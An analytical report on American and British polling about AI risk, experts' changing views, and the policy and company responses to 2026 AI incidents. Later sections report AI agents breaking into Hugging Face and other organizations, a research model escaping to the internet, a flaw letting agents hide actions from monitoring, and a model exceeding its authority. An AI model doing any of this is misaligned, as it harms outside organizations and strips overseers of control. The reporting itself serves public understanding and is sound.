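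In *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2025) of Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked about 5,600 Americans between February and April 2025 how much they worried about AI, and compared the answers with those of earlier samples. Worry had risen since 2023 but hardly at all since the summer of 2024. The share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 27% to 29% between the last two waves, and 56% still worried only a little or not at all.

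Elsey and Moss summarize these changes with the probability of superiority, the chance that a randomly chosen person from the later survey is more worried than one from the earlier survey. Ties count as half, so 50% means no change. For the 2025 wave, the probability was 59% against April 2023, 57% against June 2023 and 51% against the summer of 2024. The measure compares different people, so Elsey and Moss are mistaken to take the first two figures to mean that 57–59% of adults would report more worry than they would have in 2023. The same figures could result if a minority became much more worried and everyone else stayed the same.

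Pew's national figure combines different trends among older and younger adults. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), concern among people aged 30 and over rose mainly in the first two years, but concern among younger adults has kept rising. In June 2026 it reached 55% among younger adults, the first majority in that group.

Worry about jobs may explain part of the difference. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States rose from 61% to 73%. This worry is reasonable for young adults, but it is separate from concern about AI risk.

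### Concern about extinction

The table shows the share of Americans who told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race. The 2023 figures come from YouGov (2023) for April and YouGov (2023) for November, the 2024 figure from MarketingProfs, and the last two from YouGov (2025).

| Poll | Concerned about extinction |
| --- | --- |
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
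| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern about extinction fell ten points by the end of 2024, while Pew's measure of general unease stayed flat. The fall is too large to be chance. The rise in 2025 is less certain, since the June poll had a margin of error of about four points. YouGov didn't link the rise to any particular AI system.

The April 2023 poll was taken three weeks after the release of GPT-4, so this series can't show whether concern jumped when ChatGPT came out. Concern may have spiked around the time of that poll and then faded. One possible reason is that warnings about extinction took up less of the news in 2024. Another is that more people had used a chatbot and found it helpful, which made participants less worried in the British experiment with ChatGPT. In June 2025, 51% of weekly users expected AI to be good for society, compared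 with 26% of everyone. But optimists may use AI more, and in the late 2024 poll, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more concerned about extinction than the nation as a whole (49% compared with 36%).

The dip also makes it unlikely that liberals' concern about extinction rose steadily between YouGov's 2023 and 2026 polls.

In YouGov's polls, the share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Pew found almost no change in the share who were uneasy about AI, which was 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025. The different questions may explain some of the gap, since a person can be uneasy about AI for years before deciding that it will do more harm than good. Recruitment may also matter, because anyone can join YouGov's panel, whereas Pew recruits people at random.

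*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves out polls of volunteers because they can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the same question to a random sample and got 3%. Errors like this affect the level of a figure more than its trend, as long as the same kinds of people join the panel each year.

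Well before ChatGPT's release, YouGov began asking Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. According to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023), 5% chose robots or AI in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in the middle of 2023. The share rose two points in six years and then ten in about fifteen months, which is the best evidence of a sudden rise in concern about extinction itself.

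But the same Britons were no more likely than before to expect an extinction event in their lifetime, so they seem only to have ranked AI higher among the possible causes. YouGov also ran the 2023 poll within days of the Statement on AI Risk, when the subject was in the headlines, so some of the ten-point rise may have faded later, as concern did in the United States.

More Britons also wanted the government to plan for threats from robots and AI. YouGov's figures imply that support for such plans was 27% in 2016, 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023, so it was clearly rising before the jump in 2023. However, planning is a mild request, and about as many people wanted plans for meteorites.

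A commenter in the forum discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* pointed out that "How concerned are you?" in YouGov's American question is ambiguous. Respondents may report how worried they are given how likely they think extinction is, or they may report how bad it would be, which nearly everyone thinks is very bad. The ambiguity could raise the figures in every wave, but it doesn't easily explain why they fell and rose again.

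### Who changed, and who joined in

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares surveys of 1,514 Swiss adults in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023. Respondents rated how acceptable it was for AI to help make decisions in seven situations, and said how much control people should keep. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven. Across all the situations, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving the decision entirely to people rose from 18% to 26%.

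Before answering, respondents read a definition of AI that gave examples such as Amazon's Alexa and self-driving cars, so some of the distrust that grew in those 17 months seems to have spread beyond chatbots. But the questions were about who should make decisions, and a person can want a human to make them without fearing for humanity's survival.

Opinion also changed among local American officials. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues polled 524 elected county, city and township officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later.

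| View | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI should be regulated | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who say so | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who say so | 75% | 84% |
| AI's effects up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's effects up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

These are large changes for one year, and the gap between the parties on regulation fell from 32 points to 16. Hatz and colleagues couldn't rule out other influences in the same period, but they thought it reasonable to expect further jumps in support for regulation as AI advances. Pew's polls have been flat since 2023, which is a reason to doubt this, although Pew asks the general public about feelings and not about regulation.

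Neither study had a comparable group of people who had missed ChatGPT, so anything else that happened between the two waves could have contributed to the change, including a general loss of trust in technology companies. The people who answered also changed. For example, American voters elected many local officials in November 2022, so some officials in the second wave may have replaced predecessors who were less worried about AI. Weighting a sample by age, sex or party doesn't fix this if worried people become more willing to answer questions about AI once it is in the news. Pew reduces the problem by asking about AI as part of a larger survey.

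If a survey is under way when big news breaks, researchers can compare people who answered in the days before with people who answered in the days after. The earlier respondents serve as an approximate control group, provided the survey company contacted people in random order. This comparison would capture the first reaction, but not whether it lasted.

Public opinion can seem to change when different people join a discussion, even if few people change their minds. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT by 1.6 million users, posted between its release and 1 February 2023. The tone became more critical over those two months, mainly because the users who joined later were more sceptical. People who had tweeted early mostly kept their opinions.

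The share of favourable opinions about an AI system can fall without anyone changing their mind, if the people who join the discussion later are more sceptical. Suppose 100 programmers tweet about ChatGPT in the first week, and 70 of them like it. If the programmers' views stay the same but 100 writers join over the next month, and only 40 of them like it, the favourable share drops from 70% to 55%. Rauchfleisch and colleagues found a similar pattern. Users with programming or mathematical skills tended to arrive earlier and be more positive, while those who wrote for a living came later and were more sceptical.

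National culture fits the pattern less well. People in more individualist countries joined the discussion earlier, but they were also more negative, which should have made the early discussion more critical. The study stops six weeks before GPT-4's release, so it covers only the beginning of the period in which Pew's figure jumped.

*Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) studied about three million tweets posted up to March 2023 and found a generally positive tone, especially when people were playing with ChatGPT. Illustrators were the exception, mainly because companies had used artists' work to build image generators. Interest in AI rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, but the topic that grew most was cryptocurrency, so a surge of attention to AI can have little to do with AI's dangers.

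### After the incidents of 2026

Pew's latest survey ended in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and the resignations and warnings of September. Quinnipiac polled Americans both before and after these events. In April 2025, 44% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that this had risen to 55% by March 2026. In late September it was 53%, which Quinnipiac University Poll described as little changed.

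The large rise came in the year before the summer's events. If those events had been a fire alarm for the general public, it should have come after them. Jobs may again be part of the reason for the rise. According to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities grew from 56% to 70% between April 2025 and March 2026. However, an AI system that breaks into another company doesn't obviously affect anyone's daily life, so this question could have missed a rise in concern about AI risk.

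Results from other polls are mixed. The small rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll between August and September could be chance, but YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a fast change in a poll from the same weeks. Comparing September with the previous year will often show a rise that comparing it with August won't.

Quinnipiac's September poll is also inconclusive. It found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten" human survival, 30 points higher than YouGov's figure for June 2025. But YouGov asked about AI ending the human race, and people can much more easily be concerned about a potential threat. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves.

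Wording has large effects on simpler questions too. In Roser's comparison of five high-quality polls, 9% of Americans gave Pew a positive answer about AI, while 34% told Quinnipiac in March that it would do more good than harm. Pew offers a middle answer, which over a third of respondents chose. Negative answers still outnumbered positive ones in all five polls. In the newest, an Ipsos poll from October 2026, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

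How much the parties differ in their concern about AI also depends on the question. In June 2026, Pew found that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". But in Politico's poll that month, as reported by The Blaze, 17% of voters on both the left and the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, while 26% on the left and 17% on the right chose the next category down, a "significant risk". It is too early to call fear of extinction a partisan view.

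Many people want AI companies to slow down, but the share again depends on the options a poll offers. Quinnipiac offered four, and 30% of respondents said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. In Politico's poll, 48% supported a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. CBS News reported that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. These results are compatible because halting development until safety checks are done is a much smaller step than giving up AI.

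### Worry and priority

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as one of their top two issues.

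These numbers imply that about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction gave AI priority, compared with 5% to 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes the comparison imprecise, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made little difference to what people wanted politicians to work on.

Voters may still care about the risk, since they could name only two issues and someone who fears for her job and her rent may have named those. She may also expect extinction in fifty years, or doubt that any politician could prevent it. Some respondents may have said "likely" without thinking about it much. The Argument would need to repeat the same two questions after an event to see whether it changed voters' priorities.

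Some other possible disasters have also ranked above AI in polls. In April 2023, nearly half of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, but YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people. In the British poll of that year, 55% chose nuclear war as a likely cause, 38% chose climate change and 17% chose AI.

All these questions ask people only for their own views, so they can't reveal pluralistic ignorance. If 73% of Americans are concerned about human survival but the average person guesses that 30% are, many concerned people may be keeping quiet because they think they are in the minority. An average guess of 70% would suggest that they have some other reason for keeping quiet.

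Asking people to guess others' views would also better test whether an event worked as a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, because Pew's question would miss a change in what people think others believe.

### Researchers who changed their minds

Some well-known researchers have explained what changed their views. Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023 that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He was impressed by GPT-4 and by PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny. He also came to believe that digital systems might learn better than brains, because many copies can share what each has learned. As he came to expect faster progress, he also came to see AI as more dangerous, and he left Google so that he could talk freely about the danger.

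ChatGPT led Yoshua Bengio to expect human-level AI sooner. He told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that it might arrive within two decades and possibly within a few years, though he had once thought it was decades or even centuries away. By then he had signed the open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. He turned his research towards safety, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer kinds of AI.

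Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, mocked GPT-3's answers in The Economist in 2022. In an interview a year later, he said he was frightened that AI would soon leave people far behind. Although the two statements were only a year apart, he said his beliefs had been challenged over many years by advances in chess and Go, then machine translation, and then programs that could answer hard questions in ordinary language. He has responded mostly by writing and speaking about his fears.

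Others with similar backgrounds saw the same systems and were not alarmed. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio, argued that language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan. He dismissed the idea that AI would take over. Melanie Mitchell, who did her doctorate under Hofstadter, joined LeCun in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, where they argued against Bengio that AI was not an existential threat.

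The stories of experts who changed their minds got more attention, because an unchanged opinion isn't newsworthy. These stories show that a capability demonstration can change an expert's mind, but not how often this happens. The AI Impacts surveys are a better guide to that. In the year after ChatGPT's release, the typical researcher came to expect advanced AI sooner, as Hinton and Bengio did, but did not join them in becoming more worried about its dangers.

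Some people had tried to raise an alarm months before ChatGPT. In April 2022, a user of the forum LessWrong posted *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) in response to three announcements from one week, including PaLM. The author put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. The post urged the leaders of effective altruism (EA), a movement that includes many people who work on AI risk, to turn to advocacy among AI experts, starting with limits on computing power. The author dismissed the danger of crying wolf, predicting that AI's effects on society would be obvious within three years anyway.

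The author withdrew the call within days, mostly because of the comments. One reader also found the week's progress upsetting but pointed out that the post contained no plan. Another feared that a successful alarm would lead governments to pass hasty, badly designed rules. The author apologized for a "rash and ill-conceived" post and now thought pulling the alarm was unlikely to produce a well-coordinated effort. It was also unclear whether AI built with these methods could rapidly improve itself, the main fear behind such an alarm.

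But the author stood by the forecast. This is close to Yudkowsky's complaint that people can agree about the odds and still not act. Several readers said they were worried, so embarrassment wasn't the obvious obstacle here, but they had no agreed response.

One commenter on the post saw no reason to expect the public to turn against AI within a couple of years, and thought such shifts usually happened only after a big disaster. Sixteen months later, without such a disaster, Pew recorded its 14-point jump.

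Another commenter said they had once expected advanced AI in 60 to 90 years. AlphaGo shortened their forecast to 40 to 60 years, and GPT-2, a language model from 2019, shortened it to 15 to 30. After further progress in building larger models, they put most of the probability between 6 and 12 years. By then, the week that had alarmed the author didn't surprise them at all.

The commenter was writing from memory, so this apparent series of steps, each with its own system, may not be accurate. They dated AlphaGo's arrival to about eight years earlier, around 2014, but DeepMind didn't reveal the program until January 2016. They may also have misremembered how much the program changed their mind.

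## What companies and governments did after alarming events

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed which issues dominated debate in their field. They could also prompt interest groups to act, with some trying to widen the issue and others trying to contain it. After an oil spill, for example, environmental groups might want to discuss drilling in general, while the oil company would rather discuss the captain's carelessness.

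Attention doesn't always lead to reform. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article on focusing events, draws on the theory of political scientist John Kingdon, who divided policymaking into three streams: problems that people recognize, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, such as the public mood and who holds office. A shock can make people recognize a problem, but a law usually follows only if somebody has a proposal ready and the politics allow it. According to a student's summary on MIT OpenCourseWare, Kingdon found that powerful symbols and policymakers' own experiences mostly reinforced existing concerns.

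Birkland's lecture slides, also on MIT OpenCourseWare, compare earthquakes with hurricanes. He lists several earthquakes that each changed policy, but he found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, with as much influence on state policy. Hurricanes do enormous damage, so the size of the shock can't explain the difference. Birkland thinks ideas matter more in earthquake policy. An engineer who has spent ten years on a stricter building code can hand it to a legislator the week after an earthquake, and will probably have colleagues to lobby for it.

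If this is right, an event can change policy without being a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, because a few dozen prepared people may be enough to bring about the change. An event can also worry nearly everyone and still change policy very little.

### Covid and risky virus research

For years before 2020, biosecurity experts warned that a laboratory leak might start a pandemic. They worried most about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses deadlier or more infectious to study them. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies argues that Covid should have ended this research. Experts still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares thought even a remote chance that such work had killed millions of people was reason enough for a ban. Few scientists do the riskiest research, so a ban would also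 cause little disruption. Yet in August 2025 they found that the research was continuing largely unrestricted around the world, and they suspected that political quarrels had made a ban harder to achieve than before the pandemic.

Covid was an unusual focusing event. It unfolded over months, while governments were busy with hospitals and vaccines, and nobody could prove which problem it had exposed. If the virus came from a market, the lesson was about the wildlife trade rather than lab research. American policy changed in May 2025, five years and two changes of president later, when President Trump cut off federal money for some gain-of-function research.

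The United States had responded faster to a much smaller shock. In October 2014 it paused funding for some of the same research after a series of nonfatal accidents at government laboratories. Everyone agreed on where those accidents had happened, and that may have mattered more than their severity.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a warning shot would teach an AI company much less than the Apollo 1 fire taught NASA. The fire killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA traced it to a probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaky coolant pipe in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and later landed six of the seven crews it sent to the Moon's surface. When an AI system misbehaves, Yudkowsky and Soares say, nobody can find a comparable fault, so the company retrains the system until the behaviour becomes rare.

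### What lasted from 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. About a week later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company announced a pause. A one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI followed in May.

Governments responded in the autumn. President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October that required companies to tell the government about the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. Two days later Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

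The reporting requirement lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to PPC Land, and AGORA, a database of AI policy, now lists the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as defunct. The testing institutes that Britain and the United States set up around the time of the summit survived, although both governments later removed the word "safety" from their names. The lasting results of 2023 therefore included some staff who knew how to test AI systems and a detailed proposal that governments do so before release, but no American federal rule that companies had to obey.

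### What Mythos changed

Trump's officials had mocked the idea of government review of AI models before release, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. They returned to the idea in the spring of 2026 because of a capability demonstration. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in much of the world's software, and gave access only to a small group of trusted partners. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then head of the Federal Reserve, soon called the chief executives of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the model.

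The US government changed course abruptly. Only two months after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk," the White House began to consider vetting every new AI model before it went on sale, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

The resulting order was much milder. Fortune (2026) reported that the May draft let companies volunteer their best models for up to 90 days of testing. Trump cancelled the signing ceremony on 21 May because he feared losing America's lead over China. On 2 June, without a ceremony, he signed a version that cut the maximum to 30 days and kept testing voluntary. The White House insisted that it was not overseeing all new models. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that people who want faster AI development were still in charge, even though Mythos had seemed about to change policy dramatically.

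Kingdon's streams help explain this. Mythos supplied a problem, but the administration was divided over the proposals. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent privately complained about the slow pace and clashed with the White House's top cybersecurity official. TechCentral.ie describes Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as a middle camp that wanted companies to give the government a first look voluntarily. Trump nearly signed their proposal in May, and the June order kept its main idea. Platformer notes that other officials were meanwhile pressing Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon state bills on AI safety.

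The government took one binding step soon afterwards. In mid-June, the Brennan Center (2026) described a "chaotic federal ban" imposed the week before on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Such a ban can cost a company a lot of money, but it only restricts who may use a powerful system and doesn't limit how fast anyone builds the next one.

### The pauses after the break-in

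In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its own models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured tests. It announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

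Industry employees also began to call for a slower pace in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would too. Neither man could carry out the rest of the plan alone, because it depends on rivals and governments.

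Eight days after the essay, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had teams of agents look for ways out of its closed test environments, and they found several, including some that reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed those flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

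The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research later reported more weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

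Eleven days is 3% of a year, so this was a modest sacrifice. OpenAI made a larger one at the end of September, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorized to do. The delay was easier to bear because OpenAI had begun releasing the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month, but withholding a product is still a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter.

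### Washington and Beijing

Congress also had a chance to act on AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressing their leaders for a vote on their AI bill in mid-September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Two days later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the November elections as "essentially shut".

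On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

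Trump called the accord morally binding. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force to coordinate federal work so that America stays ahead in AI. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, also reports that Trump doesn't share the fear that AI could escape human control, and says nobody can put the brakes on its development.

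The White House did not announce dates until 3 December. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. They also "will aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The dates are not legally binding.

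Talks with China followed a similar course. In late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and a dialogue that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the leaders' next meeting, Bessent said the aims included sharing good ways to test advanced models and setting up a direct line for warning each other about serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

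Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent announced that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This position goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons, but neither country could easily check whether the other was complying. Xi also told Trump that they should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This remark was much more relevant to AI risk than the rest of the talks.

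Trump's own position is unclear. He told the same summit that the United States would not allow "anything to control or stifle SI", according to ABP Live's *APEC Summit*. Soon afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026) in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. He also rejected rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

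Before Shenzhen, American voters had given Democrats control of both houses of Congress. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centers, which people can oppose because of electricity bills or noise without thinking about AI risk. The same voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers.

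The new Democratic majority in Congress can hold hearings and demand documents, but it will struggle to pass laws. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is already reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced AI, but her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

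Some members of Congress are preparing for the next incident. In Kingdon's terms, they are getting a proposal and its supporters ready before the policy window opens. More than two dozen members from both parties have joined a new House caucus that plans to quickly investigate the causes of AI failures and advise Congress on its response. House Democrats have also asked five leading companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.

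The table separates binding acts from voluntary ones, and compares what they cost.

| Act in 2026 | Did it bind anyone? | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June order on reviewing models before release | No | Up to 30 days' delay for companies that volunteer |
| June ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5 | Yes | Foreign customers |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in the summer | No | Several weeks of some kinds of training |
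| Amodei's essay and Altman's reply | No | Little, until evaluators move in |
| OpenAI's September pause | No | 11 days of training its most capable models |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Sales of a new product |
| White House accord | No | Auditors' fees and directors' time |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Not in any enforceable way | Little so far |
| Ballot measures on data centers | Yes | Fewer or costlier sites |

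California and New York had both enacted laws on the most advanced AI by the end of 2025, before Mythos and the break-in. These were the main binding American rules on AI safety, and the Senate draft would have overridden state laws.

### Alarm, nudge or damage control

The events of 2026 didn't work as a fire alarm for governments. A president promised at a summit that he wouldn't let anyone control AI, which would have been embarrassing if everyone had known that everyone else thought it was time to act. National polls also moved little in the weeks after the incidents. The change was bigger inside the industry, where the heads of two rival companies publicly agreed that AI development needed pacing.

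OpenAI's behaviour looks more like a response to accumulated signals. The September escape was far less serious than the July attack, but OpenAI responded to it with a broader pause. If OpenAI had judged each incident on its own, the broader pause should have followed the July attack. Under the Lemoine effect, the second reaction should also have been weaker than the first.

But a company that fears lawsuits would behave in much the same way. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. Each new break-in made OpenAI look more negligent. A draft bill by Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make developers liable when an AI system does harm in a way that would be illegal for a person, such as by breaking into a company's computers.

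The repairs fit this explanation. OpenAI patched software, tightened its networks and went back to training the same kind of system. Under the White House accord, companies are to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", a phrase that seems to describe the July attack. These measures protect outsiders from today's agents but would do less against a future system capable of finding flaws nobody had thought to patch.

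OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. It was based on the model's behaviour in internal tests, before any customer could be harmed. That suggests concern about control, but OpenAI may also have feared being sued, since a model that exceeds its authority is the one most likely to cause the next lawsuit. Delaying a model that deceived its own testers without exposing outsiders to harm would be clearer evidence of concern about control, because fear of being sued would not explain it well.

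### Thresholds set in advance

AI companies also tried to build their own alarms. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. In both, the company names dangerous abilities, tests its models for them, and says what safeguards it will apply once a model has them. This resembles the alarm Grace proposed, except that she wanted respected institutions outside the companies to agree on the response.

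Such a threshold could avoid two of the problems Yudkowsky described. Nobody would have to argue about whether a feat is impressive enough after an AI achieves it, and an employee who wants to stop could cite the policy without looking timid.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model counted as "Critical" in cybersecurity if, roughly, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. If a model reached this level, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified good enough safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and it paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model. Two days later it began releasing Astra but limited the strongest hacking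 abilities to a small group of testers.

The threshold had some effect. OpenAI told the public that its model had reached the most dangerous level on the company's own scale, which few companies would disclose unless a policy required it. OpenAI also restricted what ordinary customers could do with the model. But the release came only 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the tests and decided when its safeguards were good enough. In August it was already planning to rewrite its safety rules.

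Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company announced Mythos two months later.

A critic can reasonably say that the promise meant little if Anthropic could withdraw it before keeping it required a real sacrifice. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a careful company that stops alone may just give the lead to a careless one. Suppose each company would lose 2 points if they all paused, but a company that paused alone would lose 10. A company that values the extra safety at 5 points should want everyone to pause but refuse to go first. Amodei's call for the industry to coordinate its pace fits this reasoning. The same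 reasoning implies that the old pledge was an unreliable alarm, because it was least likely to hold when competition was fiercest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

Anthropic still paused some of its training that summer, after its models broke into other organizations. So the company didn't need its old pledge to make a limited pause, though outsiders have less reason to expect a long one under the new policy.

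A law would be harder for one company to rewrite. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has privately shared with members of Congress. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if the model could foreseeably and soon cause more than $1 billion in losses, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. None of the incidents that companies have disclosed did that much harm, but the test concerns risk rather than past damage, so a judge would have to decide how bad the next escape might be. Lawyers would argue about that much as people argued about the Hugging Face attack.

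### Demonstrations for officials

Some people have tried to persuade officials by showing them what AI can do. In May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a Senate hearing by playing a recording in which software that had cloned his voice read remarks written by ChatGPT. More than three years later, he was still asking for a vote on an AI bill.

President Biden saw fake pictures of himself and his dog, and heard how software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. His aide Bruce Reed told the Associated Press in October 2023 that Biden was as impressed and alarmed as anyone, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given him more to worry about. Biden signed his executive order on AI that month. The demonstrations may have made him more eager to sign it, but his staff had other reasons to write an order. Reed was also promoting the new policy, so he is likely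 to have remembered the most striking stories.

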